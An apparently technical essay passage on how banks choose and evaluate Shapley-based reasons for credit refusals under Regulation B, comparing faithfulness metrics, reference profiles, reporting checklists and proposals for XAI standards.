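US lenders give the principal reasons for refusing credit in an adverse action notice. Regulation B implements the duty to send one, which dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulation does not set a number of reasons, though the CFPB discourages listing more than four. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to the interpretation as quoted by Shanklin and colleagues. The lender may not leave out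 a principal reason, but it need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

In 2022 the CFPB clarified that the duty to give accurate reasons in the notices applies in full to complex algorithms, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. The new rule drops the "effects test" for policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special-purpose credit programmes. None of these changes concerns the notices, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the duty still stands.

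The interpretation requires no particular method but gives two examples. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants at or just above the passing mark, or below the average of all applicants. Both methods suit a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. The shortfall on each factor is then the additive score above, with a group of applicants as the baseline. The two groups can produce different reasons, and the lender can legally choose either baseline, even for the simplest models. If factors interact, the model may not have a separate score for each factor to compare.

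Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for explaining why a credit model rejected an applicant, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. They group related inputs into factors an applicant would understand, such as credit history. They then compare the applicant with an approved reference profile and use Baseline Shapley to divide the difference in log-odds of default among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons for the rejection.

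Shanklin and colleagues show that, among notices with the same number of reasons, this choice maximises a version of faithfulness correlation. The metric sets groups of factors to their reference values and correlates the fall in log-odds with the share of the notice's reasons in each group. A bank that adopts the procedure therefore also adopts an evaluation metric, and it needs to justify the choices built into that metric.

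The reference profile is one of them. Suppose the log-odds rise by 0.05 for each percentage point of available credit in use and by 1 for each missed payment. An applicant uses 80 per cent of her credit and has missed two payments.

| Reference profile | Its log-odds | Score for credit use | Score for missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent in use, none missed | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 60 per cent in use, none missed | 3 | 1 | 2 |
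| 40 per cent in use, one missed | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The Wells Fargo illustration used a strong reference profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, which the procedure also permits. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and an applicant learns more from seeing where she fell short of the standard than from being compared with an excellent customer. The official example that uses applicants near the passing mark supports their view, although the other official example shows that the law doesn't require such a reference.

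Their argument rules out the first row but gives no basis for choosing between the other two if the threshold is just above 3. Both profiles would barely pass, but they lead to opposite principal reasons. Averaging over many applicants near the threshold, as in the official example, at least avoids relying on one arbitrary profile.

Joint effects make it harder to decide which factors to report. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice limited to two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. If the credit use figure were wrong, correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors, but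 the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Comparing three possible notices shows how the metrics divide.

| Reasons in the notice | Average Shapley score | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 2.75 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Short history and delinquency | 2.5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Short history and high credit use | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |

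The notice that scores best on sufficiency is the one the bank's ranking selects, while the notice that scores best on comprehensiveness names the short history. Shanklin and colleagues think the notices' educational purpose is a reason against using the Shapley ranking here, but they do not propose ranking factors by their separate effects. If the penalty of 4 applied whenever *either* factor was bad, correcting only one would change nothing, so both would have a separate effect of zero.

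Baseline Shapley also gives each factor 2 in that case. Two applicants can therefore have identical scores even though one needs to correct only one factor and the other needs to correct both. The bank can tell them apart without running the model again, because an exact Shapley calculation already runs it on every combination of factors. If the bank kept those results, it could check whether correcting a factor missing from the notice would have helped the applicant more than correcting the ones listed. Whether such a factor is a "principal reason" is a legal question. Shanklin and colleagues leave the procedure's other choices, such as its use of a correlation, for future work.

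### Combining metrics and choosing explainers

Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting several different metrics and any disagreement between them. This keeps conflicts visible but also makes it easy to pick a favourable result afterwards. If two explanations are equally good and five unrelated metrics each favour one at random, there is a 31 in 32 chance that at least one metric favours a given explanation. The evaluator can avoid this problem by naming the metric that fits her question before seeing the results and treating the others as checks.

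The next table combines the metrics into one score for each of the three attributions from Shanklin and colleagues' proof in the previous section. Each result is rescaled so that the best of the three gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

| Attribution | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Equal weights | Half the weight on infidelity | 80% of the weight on sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
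| A: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | **0.50** | 0.10 |
| B: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.34 | **0.83** |
| C: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 0.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | **0.61** | 0.46 | 0.77 |

The remaining weight is split equally between the other two metrics. Each attribution scores highest under one set of weights. With equal weights, C scores highest at 0.61, but a reader who saw only that number would not know that C is the worst at predicting the effect of removing single features.

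Rescaling can also make the winner depend on which other attributions are compared. Suppose we add a fourth attribution, D, which is C with every score multiplied by ten. D has the same rationale as C, and therefore the same sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but its infidelity is 599.5. When infidelity is rescaled with D included, A, B and C all score above 0.95 on it. With half the weight on infidelity, the winner changes from A to C, although A and C are unchanged.

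Shanklin and colleagues mention DeepFaith among earlier attempts to unify the field. It combines ten metrics in one framework for training an explainer. Training cannot remove a conflict between metrics, so someone still has to decide how much each one counts. In the example above, only A has an infidelity of zero, but its rationale has worse sufficiency than B's, so no explainer can do best on both metrics. A trained explainer also needs testing on something other than its training metrics, because a high score on those may only show that the training worked.

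Another option is to choose the explainer case by case. Cai and colleagues observe that the best method and settings vary with the type of input, the model's architecture and the number of features, which is a good reason for a hospital to test methods on its own scans before adopting one. Choosing the highest-scoring method separately for every prediction is riskier. If five methods are equally good and their scores contain independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score will exceed their true quality by about 1.2 standard deviations of that noise on average. Two similar applicants could also get reasons based on different baselines. A lender free to choose could pick whichever explanation is hardest to contest, a danger that Shanklin and colleagues note in legal settings.

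### What to report

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. They illustrate it with SHAP scores for a credit-risk model.

| Item | What to state | Entry in the credit example |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model and the output explained | Boosted trees, probability of default |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and how scores are displayed | 14 columns of the dataset |
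| R3 | Baseline or reference distribution | 1,000 samples of the training data |
| R4 | Value function or perturbation distribution | Interventional |
| R5 | Path or sampling strategy | Exact TreeSHAP |
| R6 | Axioms satisfied and not satisfied | Completeness, symmetry, the zero rule and others |
| R7 | Approximation error, random seeds | Exact, no sampling error |
| R8 | Result of a randomisation test | Passes, similarity below 0.1 |
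| R9 | At least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| R10 | Known failure modes that apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio correlate at 0.71 |

R3 and R4 are the most useful entries, because without them a reader cannot tell which of several Shapley values was used. The example also shows that a completed form can guarantee little. It lacks the stability metric requested in R9, and the calculation is exact only for the 1,000 sampled records, so another sample would give slightly different scores.

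The infidelity of 0.012 is a larger error than it looks because it is a mean squared error on a probability. Its square root is 0.11, so the typical error is 11 percentage points, as large as the biggest score in the loan example at the start. The form doesn't include the infidelity of an all-zeros attribution for comparison.

Following the *User guidelines* for Quantus, a software library of evaluation metrics, would expose that omission. They advise including a random explanation as a control and studying how the settings affect the result, especially how inputs are altered, the normalisation, and whether scores keep their signs. The library's developers warn that the metrics' original authors have not verified its versions, and that some papers never fully defined their metrics. A report should therefore name the software and settings as well as the metric.

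A developer looking for a fault in a badly trained model needs an accurate explanation of that model, as when LIME exposed the classifier that relied on the word "Posting". The guidelines' further claim that a badly trained model will have useless explanations therefore goes too far.

When two attribution methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their baselines and value functions, and finally using more computation to measure each method's approximation error. Only a disagreement that these checks don't explain should be reported as real.

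Shanklin and colleagues recommend that evaluators report and justify the choices behind their metric, including the claim it tests. The checklist has no item for the decision that the attribution is meant to support. For a loan refusal, that item might read "reasons for refusal, compared with applicants who narrowly passed".

### Standards, simpler models and logical explanations

Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) that regulation needs standard metrics. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act sets transparency requirements for high-risk systems, but without an agreed measure, they write, any explanation is acceptable. Developers can also adjust an evaluation's settings until their method looks good. In *Unifying VXAI* (2026), Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues reviewed 362 publications, sorted their metrics into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use.

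Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge the objection that universal metrics are unrealistic because explanations serve different purposes in medical imaging and financial auditing. Others want expert judgment to play a larger part. As a compromise, Seth and Sankarapu propose a core set of shared benchmarks for properties such as fidelity and robustness, with additional metrics for each field.

Even a common core looks premature if it means fixing a metric and a passing score. Fidelity metrics conflict with one another, and some robustness metrics favour random numbers. A legal threshold would also give developers a strong incentive to raise the score without improving the explanation. For large language models, Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers haven't yet settled how to define the output and the features, since the output is a sequence and a feature could be a token, a sentence or a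 whole document.

The case for standardizing disclosure is much stronger. A regulator could require disclosure of the baseline, the value function and a random control without deciding which metric is best. The US rules on refusal notices already work somewhat like this, since they require accurate reasons but don't prescribe a method for finding them. Experts can help here too. A loan officer can judge whether a reference profile is sensible, though not whether an explanation matches the model.

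Some researchers prefer to avoid the problem by using models that people can follow directly, such as small decision trees, linear models or rules. Seth and Sankarapu say that these models are usually less accurate, and that some supposedly transparent designs, such as attention weights, don't give faithful explanations. An additive scorecard has an advantage for refusal notices because it meets the condition for one score to be enough, once the lender has chosen a baseline. The lender can measure how much accuracy the scorecard loses on its own data and decide whether a more complex model is worth the trouble of explaining.

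Logical explanations keep the complex model and replace the scores with guarantees, but the lender still has to choose which explanation to report. In the example with four factors, suppose that each factor can take only the applicant's value or the reference value, and that the lender refuses anyone whose log-odds are more than 5 above the reference. Delinquency and inquiries together guarantee a refusal. So do the short history and high credit use when combined with either delinquency or inquiries. That makes three abductive explanations, and all four factors are relevant. A lender that wants to name two reasons could use the only explanation with two factors. This produces the same notice as Baseline Shapley and still leaves out the credit-use figure that the applicant may need to check.
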